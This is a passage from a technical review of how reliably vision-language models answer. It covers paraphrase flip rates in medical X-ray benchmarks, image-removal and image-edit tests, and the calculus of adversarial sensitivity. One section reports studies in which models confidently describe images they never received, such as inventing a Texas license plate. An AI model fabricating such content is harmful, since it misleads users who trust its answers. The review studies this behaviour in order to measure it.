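| MedGemma-4B | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9 | – | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| CheXOne | 13.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| RadFM | 36.8 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini (hardest 500) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hardest 500) | 22.8 | – | – |

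The last two rows are not comparable with the rest. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the general-purpose models only on the 500 questions on which the most models flipped, which should raise these models' flip rates. GPT-5-mini also judged which paraphrases to keep, so it may have an advantage on the ones that remain. LLaVA-Rad has no PadChest entry because its heavy bias toward "yes" would have made it look very stable.

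The type of rewording affects how often answers change about as much as the model does. Swapping a word for a synonym changed 7.7% of answers, making a question more or less specific changed 7.2%, restructuring the sentence changed 8.3%, and changing its scope changed 10.4%. Paraphrases in the negation group changed 39.4%. Sadanandan and Behzadan say that this group keeps the expected answer the same, even though its name suggests otherwise.

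The negation group makes up 18% of the paraphrases, according to the paper's breakdown. If these shares and flip rates describe the same data, the group accounts for about half of all flips. The same model would have a much lower flip rate on a benchmark with fewer of these paraphrases. Any paraphrases with a changed meaning that the judge missed would probably also be in this group, so its flip rate most needs human checking.

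### One model, many flip rates

MedGemma-4B also appears in two companion papers by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* and *Consistent but Dangerous*. All three papers use the term "flip rate", but for different quantities.

| Reported rate | What it counts | Which questions | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Paraphrases that flip | PSF-Med, no subset named | *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* |
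| 6.7% | Paraphrases that flip | MIMIC-CXR, after filtering by the judge | *PSF-Med* |
| 15.6% | Questions with any flip | MIMIC-CXR | *PSF-Med* |
| 18.2% | Apparently questions with any flip | 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions on whether a finding is present | *PSF-Med* |
| 42.4% | Questions with any flip | PadChest | *PSF-Med* |
| 42.9% | Questions with any flip among five paraphrases | 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, about half with the answer "yes" | *Consistent but Dangerous* |
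| 81.7% | Questions with any flip | 861 questions from a PadChest "flip bank" | *Consistent but Dangerous* |

The first two rows are flip rates and the others are vulnerabilities, as defined here. This difference in definition can account for the increase from 6.7% to between 15.6% and 18.2%. MIMIC-CXR questions have 2.7 paraphrases on average. If each paraphrase had an independent 6.7% chance of flipping the answer, about 17% of questions (1 − 0.933^2.7) would flip at least once. For PadChest, the same calculation with a 13.1% chance per paraphrase and 4.0 paraphrases per question gives 43%, close to the reported 42.4%.

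Flips from rewording therefore seem to cluster less on particular questions than flips from image changes do. Another breakdown in PSF-Med supports this. MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% with four and 18.2% with five. These rates are slightly below the 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8% expected if flips were independent at the 4.8% rate per paraphrase that the paper gives for this comparison. Flips from rewording probably cluster less by question because they are concentrated in one type of paraphrase, the negation group, which is spread over many questions.

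The definition can't fully explain the 42.9% figure. With five paraphrases and a 6.7% flip rate, independence predicts 29%, and at most 34% of questions could be affected, however the flips were distributed. The sample is small, and 42 flips out of 98 are compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 53%. Each question's five paraphrases also span several types of rewording, including negation. If every question had one negation paraphrase with a 39% chance of flipping, those paraphrases alone would nearly account for the 42.9%.

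The choice of questions is the most likely explanation for the 81.7% rate. In the other two papers, "FlipBank" is a set of 158 pairs that Sadanandan and Behzadan collected because MedGemma-4B had flipped on them. If they chose the 861 PadChest questions in a similar way, the high rate partly reflects that selection, and it would describe how the model behaves on fragile questions rather than on X-ray questions in general.

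The 0.16% is the hardest figure to explain. It is about a fortieth of the 6.7%, although both supposedly count single paraphrases from the same benchmark. It is also far below the other rates in its own paper, which reports flips on 23 of 158 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR (14.6%) and on 13.6% of a balanced PadChest set. The percent sign may be a mistake, since a share of 0.16 is 16%, close to the 15.6% in PSF-Med. The paper doesn't confirm this, so it seems safest not to use the number.

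Which MedGemma looks steadier depends on the table. On MIMIC-CXR, the 4-billion-parameter model flips on a smaller share of paraphrases than the 27-billion-parameter one (6.7% against 10.6%) but on a larger share of questions (15.6% against 8.1%). The larger model's question-level rate is lower than its per-paraphrase rate, which should not happen on the same data, so the two tables probably use different data. The breakdown by number of paraphrases covers 4,998 MIMIC-CXR questions, whereas the final benchmark has 3,266, which suggests that the question-level figures predate the judge's filtering. If so, the close match between 6.7% and 15.6% is partly luck, and the earlier comparison in which the larger MedGemma was steadier may not hold for the final benchmark.

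### Chance agreement and free-form answers

The same flip rate means different things on different datasets, because two random guesses agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a quarter of the time on a question with four options. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) correct for chance agreement in *PARC*, a study of 22 open models, 7 datasets and 11 kinds of change. Their calibrated score is (s − r)/(1 − r) whenever s is at least r, where s is the share of answers that agree and r is the share expected from guessing. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

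The scores can be converted into the share of answers that flipped. On NYU-Depth, a set of questions that compare two images, r is 0.5. Turning the question into an instruction gave an average score of 0.79, which means about 10% of answers flipped. A wordier version of the question gave 0.49, which means about 25% flipped.

Across all seven datasets, blurring the image (0.79) did about as little harm as using an instruction (0.78), and brightening the image (0.63) did as much harm as making the question wordier (0.63). Scores were far lower for changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing a word with its opposite (0.09). For these changes, the calibrated score measures whether the model changed its answer, and 0.09 is barely above chance.

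The correction assumes that an uninformed model guesses at random, but an uninformed model that always answers "left" scores 1 on every rewording.

Schmalfuss and colleagues also averaged scores over all the input changes, including those that should alter the answer. In the InternVL2 family, these scores rose from 0.31 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.71 for the 40-billion-parameter model. Larger models scored higher within most families, but family mattered more than size, and the MedGemma figures show that the advantage of size can depend on what is counted.

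Free-form answers can mean the same thing in different words, so comparing them requires a measure of meaning. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) convert answers to vectors and count a pair as consistent if its similarity exceeds 0.7. The answers "copper", "copper" and "yes" form three pairs, of which one is consistent, so the score is 33.3%. The threshold can reject compatible answers. For example, "person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of only 0.544 by the same kind of measure.

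The most useful part of MM-R3 is its control, in which Chou and colleagues asked each model the same question about the same image four times. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs for these repeats, then for changed inputs.

| Model | Question reworded | Image restyled | Object masked in different ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 → 61 | 97 → 80 | 60 → 49 |
| GPT-4V | 76 → 55 | 98 → 53 | 37 → 34 |
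| Gemini | 87 → 58 | 76 → 53 | 68 → 45 |
| BLIP-2 | 100 → 48 | 100 → 38 | 100 → 82 |

In the masking test, the model had to name an object hidden behind lines, shapes or blocks of colour. GPT-4V's consistency was 34% when the type of mask changed and only 37% when nothing changed, so almost all of its inconsistency came from random sampling. BLIP-2, an older open model, ran with sampling off, so its whole drop in consistency from 100% to 48% in the rewording test came from the new wording.

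People were consistent on 95% of pairs in a sample of 100 masked objects, so the task is not highly ambiguous. But human checkers found that only 93% of sampled rewordings and 86% of sampled restyled images kept the original meaning. Some of the disagreement measured in those two tests is therefore legitimate.

On masked objects, too, the more consistent model was not the more accurate one. BLIP-2 was nearly twice as consistent as Gemini, but it named the right object 28% of the time, compared with 55% for Gemini. This is compatible with the finding that stable answers are more often right, because that finding compares questions within one model. This result compares different models, and a model can be stable because it gives the same few answers to many questions.

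### Measures that hide flips

Some studies of stability measure changes in accuracy instead. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) added unneeded detail to 1,000 questions. For questions with a yes-or-no or numeric answer, they used McNemar's test to decide whether a model's responses had changed. This test compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If 50 out of 500 answers changed in each direction, the test would show no effect, although a fifth of the answers had changed. The test can show that added detail lowers accuracy, as it did in most of their comparisons, but it can't show that a model is stable.

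*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a robustness score with a similar weakness. One component of the score is 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across versions of an image, so it is high for a model that is nearly always wrong, because that model's accuracy can't vary much. When the object's position varied, Phi-3-Vision named only 1.5% of objects correctly but scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness, close to the 98.3 for GPT-4o, which named 31.5% correctly.

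Another component averages the similarity of all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. With four versions, 4 of the 16 pairs match automatically, so a model whose answers had nothing in common would still score 0.25. Leaving out the self-pairs would fix this.

### How recent the figures are

Most of these numbers are for models from 2023 to 2025, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The brightness test by Jung and colleagues comes closest, since it included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its figures measure vulnerability, so the relevant comparison is the 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not the 7%. Even that comparison is rough, because the input changes and the questions differ.

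Changing the format of the input can also change the answer. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same information as text, as an image of the text, or as a mixture of the two, and none answered consistently across the three formats.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested vision-language models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction, using 2,390 recorded robot movements and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. Rewording the instruction could change the verdict on the same movement from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce the problem, but models trained specifically to score robot movements were much more stable.

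## Testing whether the answer changes when it should

A model that answers "yes" to every question about every chest X-ray has a flip rate of zero, because rewording the question or shifting the image never changes its answer. If most of the right answers are "yes", it will also look accurate. Measures of stability can't distinguish this model from one that reads every X-ray correctly. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes too.

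An answer is image-reliant if it depends on the image the model received, not just the question. The table lists four counterfactual tests of image reliance, from least to most precise. Its last column describes a perfect reader, an imaginary model that is always right when it has the real image and otherwise guesses from the question.

| Test | What the model receives | When a perfect reader's answer changes |
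|---|---|---|
| Removal | The question alone | When its guess is wrong |
| Blank image | The question and a plain grey, white or black picture | When its guess is wrong |
| Swap | The question and another real image | When the two images have different right answers |
| Edit | The question and the same image with one fact altered | Always |

An unchanged answer is therefore not always a fault. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" for 81% of the images in a set, and a model always answers correctly when it has the image and guesses "yes" when it doesn't. Removing the image changes only 19% of the model's answers, and swapping in a random image from the set changes about 31% (2 × 0.81 × 0.19). If the right answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", both figures would be 50%. These two tests therefore have no obvious passing score, unlike the edit test.

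### Taking the image away

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the blank-image and swap tests on 2,499 PSF-Med questions about whether a finding is present in a Boston X-ray. They call the first test "text-only", but the model still received a uniform grey image (or white, according to an appendix). For the swap, they used a random X-ray from another patient. CheXagent is another medical VLM.

| Measure | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
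|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with any flip | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

The swap results add to the evidence that some of MedGemma-27B's steadiness in this test comes from the question text. Sadanandan and Behzadan found more evidence of this when they reworded the questions but showed only blank images. MedGemma-4B flipped on 44.3% of questions about the presence of a finding, far more than with real X-rays, so the real X-rays were steadying its answers. MedGemma-27B, also with blank images, flipped on only 15.2%.

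These figures don't establish a general trade-off between steadiness and image use. CheXagent flips more than either MedGemma model, yet it keeps its answer on a blank image more often than MedGemma-4B does. It is also unclear how far any model falls short of a perfect reader, because the paper doesn't report how common the findings were. If a finding appeared in a fifth of the X-rays, two random X-rays would have different right answers 32% of the time, close to MedGemma-4B's 30.8%.

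Models can confidently describe an image they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Most models described missing images more often when the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

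Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. This share is somewhat inflated because it counts lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require a microscope image.

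Clues in the questions explain part of this. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions contain clues to the answers, but it doesn't show that the other models used the same clues.

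The wording of the prompt affects the removal test. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. An investigator who adds such a warning changes both the image and the prompt, and may underestimate how much the model can do from text alone. It's better to delete the image and leave the prompt unchanged.

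Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, so it can't be a pure measure of how well the model reads images. The filter leaves only questions that the model guessed wrong without the image, so any tendency to repeat those guesses when it sees the image lowers its score. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

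### Four classes of answers

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan combined the removal test with rewording. They call a question consistent if the model gives the same answer to it and to all five of its paraphrases. They call it image-reliant if the answer to the original question changes when they leave the image out of the input. These two properties divide the questions into four classes.

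| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one paraphrase | Fragile | Worst |

They tested five configurations: MedGemma-4B as released, two versions fine-tuned for consistency (in five layers or in all 34), LLaVA-Rad as released, and a version of LLaVA-Rad fine-tuned in the same way. The questions came from MIMIC-CXR (98 questions, about half with the answer "yes") and PadChest (861 questions, 81% "yes"). For LLaVA-Rad, only 78 of the MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 of the PadChest questions were usable.

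The released LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 1.5% of the PadChest questions, the lowest rate in the study. The other 98.5% were all Dangerous, since the model gave the same answers without the X-ray. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions that flipped had a correlation of −0.89 with the share that were Dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that making a model more consistent tends to make it rely less on the image.

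### How much of the correlation is built in

A question has to be consistent to count as Dangerous, so the Dangerous share can't exceed one minus the share that flips. This alone produces a negative correlation between the two shares. Suppose that removing the image left 75% of consistent answers unchanged in every setting. The Dangerous share would be 0.75 × (1 − the share that flips), and the correlation would be a perfect −1, even though consistency was unrelated to image use.

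A fairer measure is the share of consistent questions whose answer stays the same without the image. The table shows this share, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR: any flip | MIMIC-CXR: unchanged, of consistent | PadChest: any flip | PadChest: unchanged, of consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 43% | 45% | 82% | 49% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 20% | 73% | 44% | 95% |
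| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 4% | 82% | 24% | 80% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 31% | 94% | 1.5% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 22% | 72% | 25% | 60% |

On this measure, the correlation weakens to −0.57, which could be chance with only ten data points. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, the unchanged share still rises as the model becomes more consistent. But on the same dataset, fine-tuning made LLaVA-Rad flip less and also made its consistent answers rely more on the image. So training for consistency doesn't have to reduce a model's use of the image.

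Another measure, the share of all answers (consistent or not) that stay the same without the image, has no built-in ceiling. It still correlates with flipping, at −0.83, but that figure depends heavily on the two released models' results on PadChest. MedGemma-4B flipped on 82% of those questions, possibly because Sadanandan and Behzadan had picked questions on which it flips, and LLaVA-Rad is heavily biased toward "yes" there. Without those two data points, the correlation is about −0.49.

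The method would also misjudge a model that read every PadChest X-ray perfectly. The right answer is "yes" to 81% of the questions, so if that model always guessed "yes" without the image, 81% of its answers would stay the same and be classed as Dangerous. The models' actual guesses were often more accurate than always answering "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan report the accuracy of each class, which is enough to work out how accurate the models were without the image, because when there are only two possible answers, any answer that changes must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By this calculation, MedGemma-4B got about 98% of the PadChest questions right without the X-ray and 42% with it. A model that guessed equally well and also read every X-ray perfectly would have about 98% of its answers classed as Dangerous.

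Oddly, a model does much worse when it is given the X-ray. The selection of questions may explain some of this, and their wording may give away the answers, or some labels may be wrong. Whatever the reason, the PadChest figures are weak evidence of whether a model uses the image. The same calculation explains what Sadanandan and Behzadan call the accuracy trap. If a guess from the text is nearly always right, an answer that differs from it will usually be wrong. For the version with five fine-tuned layers, 99.6% of Dangerous answers were right, compared with 26.1% of Ideal ones.

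MIMIC-CXR gives better evidence because its answers are evenly split. If the questions don't hint at the answers, a model that reads every image correctly should keep about half of its answers when the image is removed. MedGemma-4B kept 45%, which is close to that, but the version with all layers fine-tuned kept 82%. This is the study's best evidence that training for consistency can make a model rely less on the image, but it comes from one model and 98 questions.

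### Unfamiliar inputs and hidden effects

A common objection to blank images is that they are unlike anything in the training data. A model might change its answer because the input is strange, which would make it seem to rely on the image when it doesn't. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with removing the image in *Mirage Probes*. If a model gives one confident answer without the image and a different one with it, it may have read the image, or the presence of a picture may have led it to make up a different answer. They label such cases ambiguous.

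Trying several kinds of blank image helps only a little. In PSF-Med, random noise gave results within 2% of those for plain images, but noise doesn't look like an X-ray either. Swapping in another patient's X-ray is a better check because the replacement is a real X-ray. In their four-class study, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried five random replacements for each question. Dangerous answers stayed the same in 78–97% of swaps, depending on the setting, which supports the label. But Ideal answers, which had all changed when the image was missing, also stayed the same in 26–77% of swaps. At the upper end of that range, the answer may depend more on having an X-ray than on which one. The paper doesn't report how often the replacement X-ray had the same correct answer as the original, so some of these unchanged answers may be correct.

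The opposite error is also possible, because an image can affect a model without changing its answer. Removing the X-ray changed LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on PadChest, and the change was close to zero for only 0.5% of questions, but it wasn't large enough to turn a "yes" into a "no".

*NaturalBench* (2024), which pairs each question with two photographs that need different answers, shows how common this can be. The researchers found similar photographs by looking for pairs whose captions two older image-matching models mixed up. They then had ChatGPT write questions with different answers for the two photographs, and kept only those on which two human annotators agreed. A model gets a point only if it is right about both photographs. People scored 94.6%, OpenAI's o3 73.4% and GPT-4o 64.4%.

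A model normally picks whichever of the two options it gives the higher probability. The researchers then moved this cut-off separately for each question, so that the model had to give different answers to the two photographs. GPT-4o's score rose from 65% to 94%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6% to 86.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

Before concluding that a model ignores the image, an investigator should record its probabilities as well as its answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for a picture with two butterflies and "no" for a picture with one, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. It answers "yes" both times, so it fails, but the missing butterfly did lower the probability. A cut-off of 0.8 would make both answers right. That isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing in advance that the correct answers differ.

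### Editing only the fact in question

Two photographs of different scenes differ in many ways, and any of the differences might change a model's answer. Editing one photograph gives a much more specific result. Suppose the model is asked whether a photograph shows two butterflies, and an edit paints out one of them but leaves everything else alone. If the model still answers "yes", it has missed the change in the number of butterflies. Blurring the butterfly is easier than painting it out, but it may leave no clear right answer.

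A good edit is hard to make automatically. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) sets rules for editing images used in four-option questions. The edit may change only one object or one attribute, it must make one of the wrong options clearly true and the original answer clearly false, and it can't depend on tiny details or a new camera angle. An image generator following these rules successfully edited 4,396 of 5,079 images (86.6%). *CounterCount* (2026), which changes the number of parts such as ears or wheels, adds a human reviewer who checks the count in each image and requests a new image if the count is wrong.

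Editing an image can also leave traces that affect the answer. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) mentions this risk as a reason to supplement edited images with other methods. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) control for it in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by generating the ordinary images with the same software as the altered ones. If the model does well on the ordinary images, the software's style can't fully explain its errors on the altered ones.

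Many of these tests alter familiar objects so that the image conflicts with what the model has learned to expect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a puma, then asked models to count the stripes or legs. Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right every time about the unaltered objects but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers gave the count for the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

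Those scores are now out of date. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark. The best model in the original study, o4-mini, scored 20.25% on the counting questions. The newer figure may also include yes-or-no questions, so the two aren't exactly comparable. The improvement is large, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still gets about 40% of the answers wrong.

A wrong answer to an edited image doesn't always come from prior expectations, so it helps to separate the possible causes. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) sort answers into those that match the image, those that match the usual version of the object, and everything else. They also edit brain scans by replacing the tumour region in one type of MRI scan with the same region from another type. Across their five kinds of image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7%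 on the altered versions. The score on the originals is a necessary baseline because GPT-5 got about a fifth of those wrong too. The prompts also state what is usual before the question, which deliberately makes the test harder than ordinary use.

A model that answers as if an altered object were ordinary may still be able to detect the alteration. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered images, average accuracy rose to 38.14%. Wang and colleagues added 16 worked examples to the prompt, some with ordinary objects and some with altered ones. For the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, both should have risen by similar amounts. It seems the model could already detect many of the alterations, but what it had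 learned about ordinary objects had been overriding them.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. The same model became 6.3 points less accurate at counting the legs of ordinary animals, so some of the gain may come from learning to expect odd animals. Vo and colleagues also found that giving examples of altered objects didn't help. Their models were older, though, and Wang and colleagues found that smaller models gained less, so the benefit may depend on how capable the model is.

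Altered logos and five-legged pumas are also a special case, because they test whether a model can report something unlikely. Removing a butterfly from a picture to leave only one produces an ordinary image, so a model that miscounts the puma's legs might still detect that change. Testing whether a model uses the image to answer everyday questions requires edits that produce everyday images.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

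An edit that changes the answer can also serve as an explanation. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have led to a different answer, such as "If the second butterfly were missing, the model would have answered 'no'."

Searching for a counterfactual explanation closely resembles searching for an adversarial example, because both involve looking for the smallest change that produces a different answer. But a counterfactual explanation has to show a person what the answer depended on, so the change needs to be visible, realistic and easy to describe, whereas an adversarial example only has to make the model fail and the change can be invisible. A search that can alter any pixel will usually find an adversarial example first, because faint patterns that change the answer are easy to find. Investigators who want an explanation therefore limit the search to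 changes that could occur in a real photograph, such as removing an object or changing its colour.

When an edit changes the model's answer, the right answer may or may not change too. If painting out a butterfly turns "yes" into "no", the model has responded correctly. If painting out a flower does the same, the model has made a mistake, because the right answer is still "yes". The flower edit is still a valid explanation of the model's behaviour, because it shows that the answer depended on the flower.

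Edits can also test the explanations that models write for their own answers. These explanations need testing because, in *Mirage*, even the text-only model trained on X-ray questions wrote plausible descriptions of X-rays it had never received. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses an image editor to alter the visual details cited in a model's explanation, then checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. For example, if a model says it answered "yes" because it saw a butterfly on each side of a flower, the editor can remove one butterfly. If the model still answers "yes", its answer probably didn't depend on the butterflies it described.

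## Why a small change can move the output a long way

Calculus gives the simplest explanation of why a two-pixel shift or a faint adversarial pattern can flip an answer. Near any given image, each logit changes at some rate as the pixel values change, and over many pixels these small changes can add up to more than the margin between the top two logits.

### The Jacobian and the margin

The Jacobian, J, is a table of these rates, with a row for each logit and a column for each input value. If δ is a small change to the input x, then

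f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the network as linear near x. To predict a flip from answer a to rival b, an investigator takes the difference between their rows. The answer flips when

(J_b − J_a) · δ > z_a − z_b

The left side is how much b gains on a, and the right side is a's lead. If b is the strongest rival, that lead is the margin.

Suppose that a network's input has only two values and that its "yes" logit is 1.7 higher than its "no" logit. The "yes" logit changes by 2 per unit increase in the first value and by −1 per unit increase in the second. For the "no" logit, these rates are −1 and 3. Lowering the first value by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.3 changes the "yes" logit by −0.7 and the "no" logit by +1.1. "No" therefore gains 1.8 on "yes", which is just enough to flip the answer. The opposite change is the same size but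 widens the lead of "yes" to 3.5, so the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size.

The formula is exact over short distances for some networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged, so a network of ReLU units is linear until a unit switches on or off. Past that point, a different Jacobian applies. Transformers contain smoothly curved functions, so the formula is only approximate for them.

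### Average sensitivity and test accuracy

The Jacobian once looked like a promising way to tell which networks would do well on new images. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) took the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits and calculated its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They averaged this norm over test images. The norm measures how far random noise typically moves the output, not how far the worst possible change would move it.

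Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with random settings, then compared those that had learned their training images perfectly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to lose less accuracy between training and test images. The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as whether the training labels were correct or random. The choice that reduced the loss of accuracy also reduced the Jacobian norm.

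The norm is much less useful for a single image. Some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Softmax explains this, because with two possible answers, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit difference. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a confident network looks insensitive even when it is wrong. To predict whether the answer will change, it is therefore better to compare the slope of the logits with the margin. Novak and colleagues found that the norm predicted test performance less well when computed from logits, which suggests that part of their correlation came from confidence.

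### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

A Jacobian describes one input. To guarantee that no change up to a certain size can cause a flip, an investigator needs a limit on the slope everywhere that the change could lead. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. Here ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The global constant covers all possible inputs. A local constant covers only a stated region, such as all images within a certain distance of the original, and is never larger than the global one. In either case, L is the most that the Jacobian stretches any vector, at the steepest point in the region.

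In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) give the resulting guarantee that no input change of length up to margin/(√2 L) can flip the answer. The √2 allows for the chosen logit falling while its rival rises. With a margin of 1.7 and an L of 10, the safe distance is 0.12. One of their shortcut formulas takes L from the Jacobian at a single input, which can overestimate the safe distance because the network may be steeper elsewhere.

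Nobody can check the slope at every possible image, so researchers usually bound L layer by layer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives the two rules for combining these bounds. The constants multiply when one function feeds into another and add when the network adds two functions. The product of the layers' constants is a safe bound because each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most its own constant.

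The bound is loose because the layers rarely all stretch a change by their maximum for the same input. Suppose that one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and that the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. But together the layers return the original numbers, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is over a million and the true constant is still 1. The problem is worse in transformers because they add each block's input to its output. A block with a constant of 1 then contributes a factor of 2, so the bound for 32 of these blocks is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A guarantee based on that number would cover only changes too small to see.

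Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the bound grows with sequence length and the size of the input vectors. If a token divides its attention equally between two others with very different vectors, a slight change in the input can shift its attention from one to the other. Larger vectors make this shift larger and more sudden.

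Limiting the size of the vectors makes the constant finite again. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that an upper bound on it then grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as many tokens would double the bound. The true slope may be far below the bound, so a VLM doesn't necessarily become twice as sensitive when it receives a larger image. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) focuses on local constants for individual attention blocks. These take less computation than global constants and are more useful for explaining a particular flip.

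### Many tiny changes can add up

A change too small to see can have a large effect if it moves every pixel value in the most harmful direction. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and each change lowers the score, the score falls by about 0.59.

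In the worst case, each value goes up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative, so every change adds to the score, which rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or 0.59. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical effect then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is √150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.0015. The worst case is 388 times larger. For random changes to match it, each value would typically have to move by 388/255, or 1.52, which is more than the full range from black to white.

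The gap widens as images get larger. Every row of the table uses the same weights and the same step of 1/255. The last row is the resized photograph from the earlier Qwen2.5-VL example.

| Image | Values | Worst case | Random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.0031 | 0.00011 | 28 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.012 | 0.00022 | 55 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.59 | 0.0015 | 388 |
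| 644 × 476, colour | 919,632 | 3.6 | 0.0038 | 959 |

The worst case grows this quickly only if the weights stay the same size. If the weights shrank in inverse proportion to the number of input values, the worst case would not grow. In practice, *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values rises. The paper does not settle whether the main reason is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

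### Near-linearity

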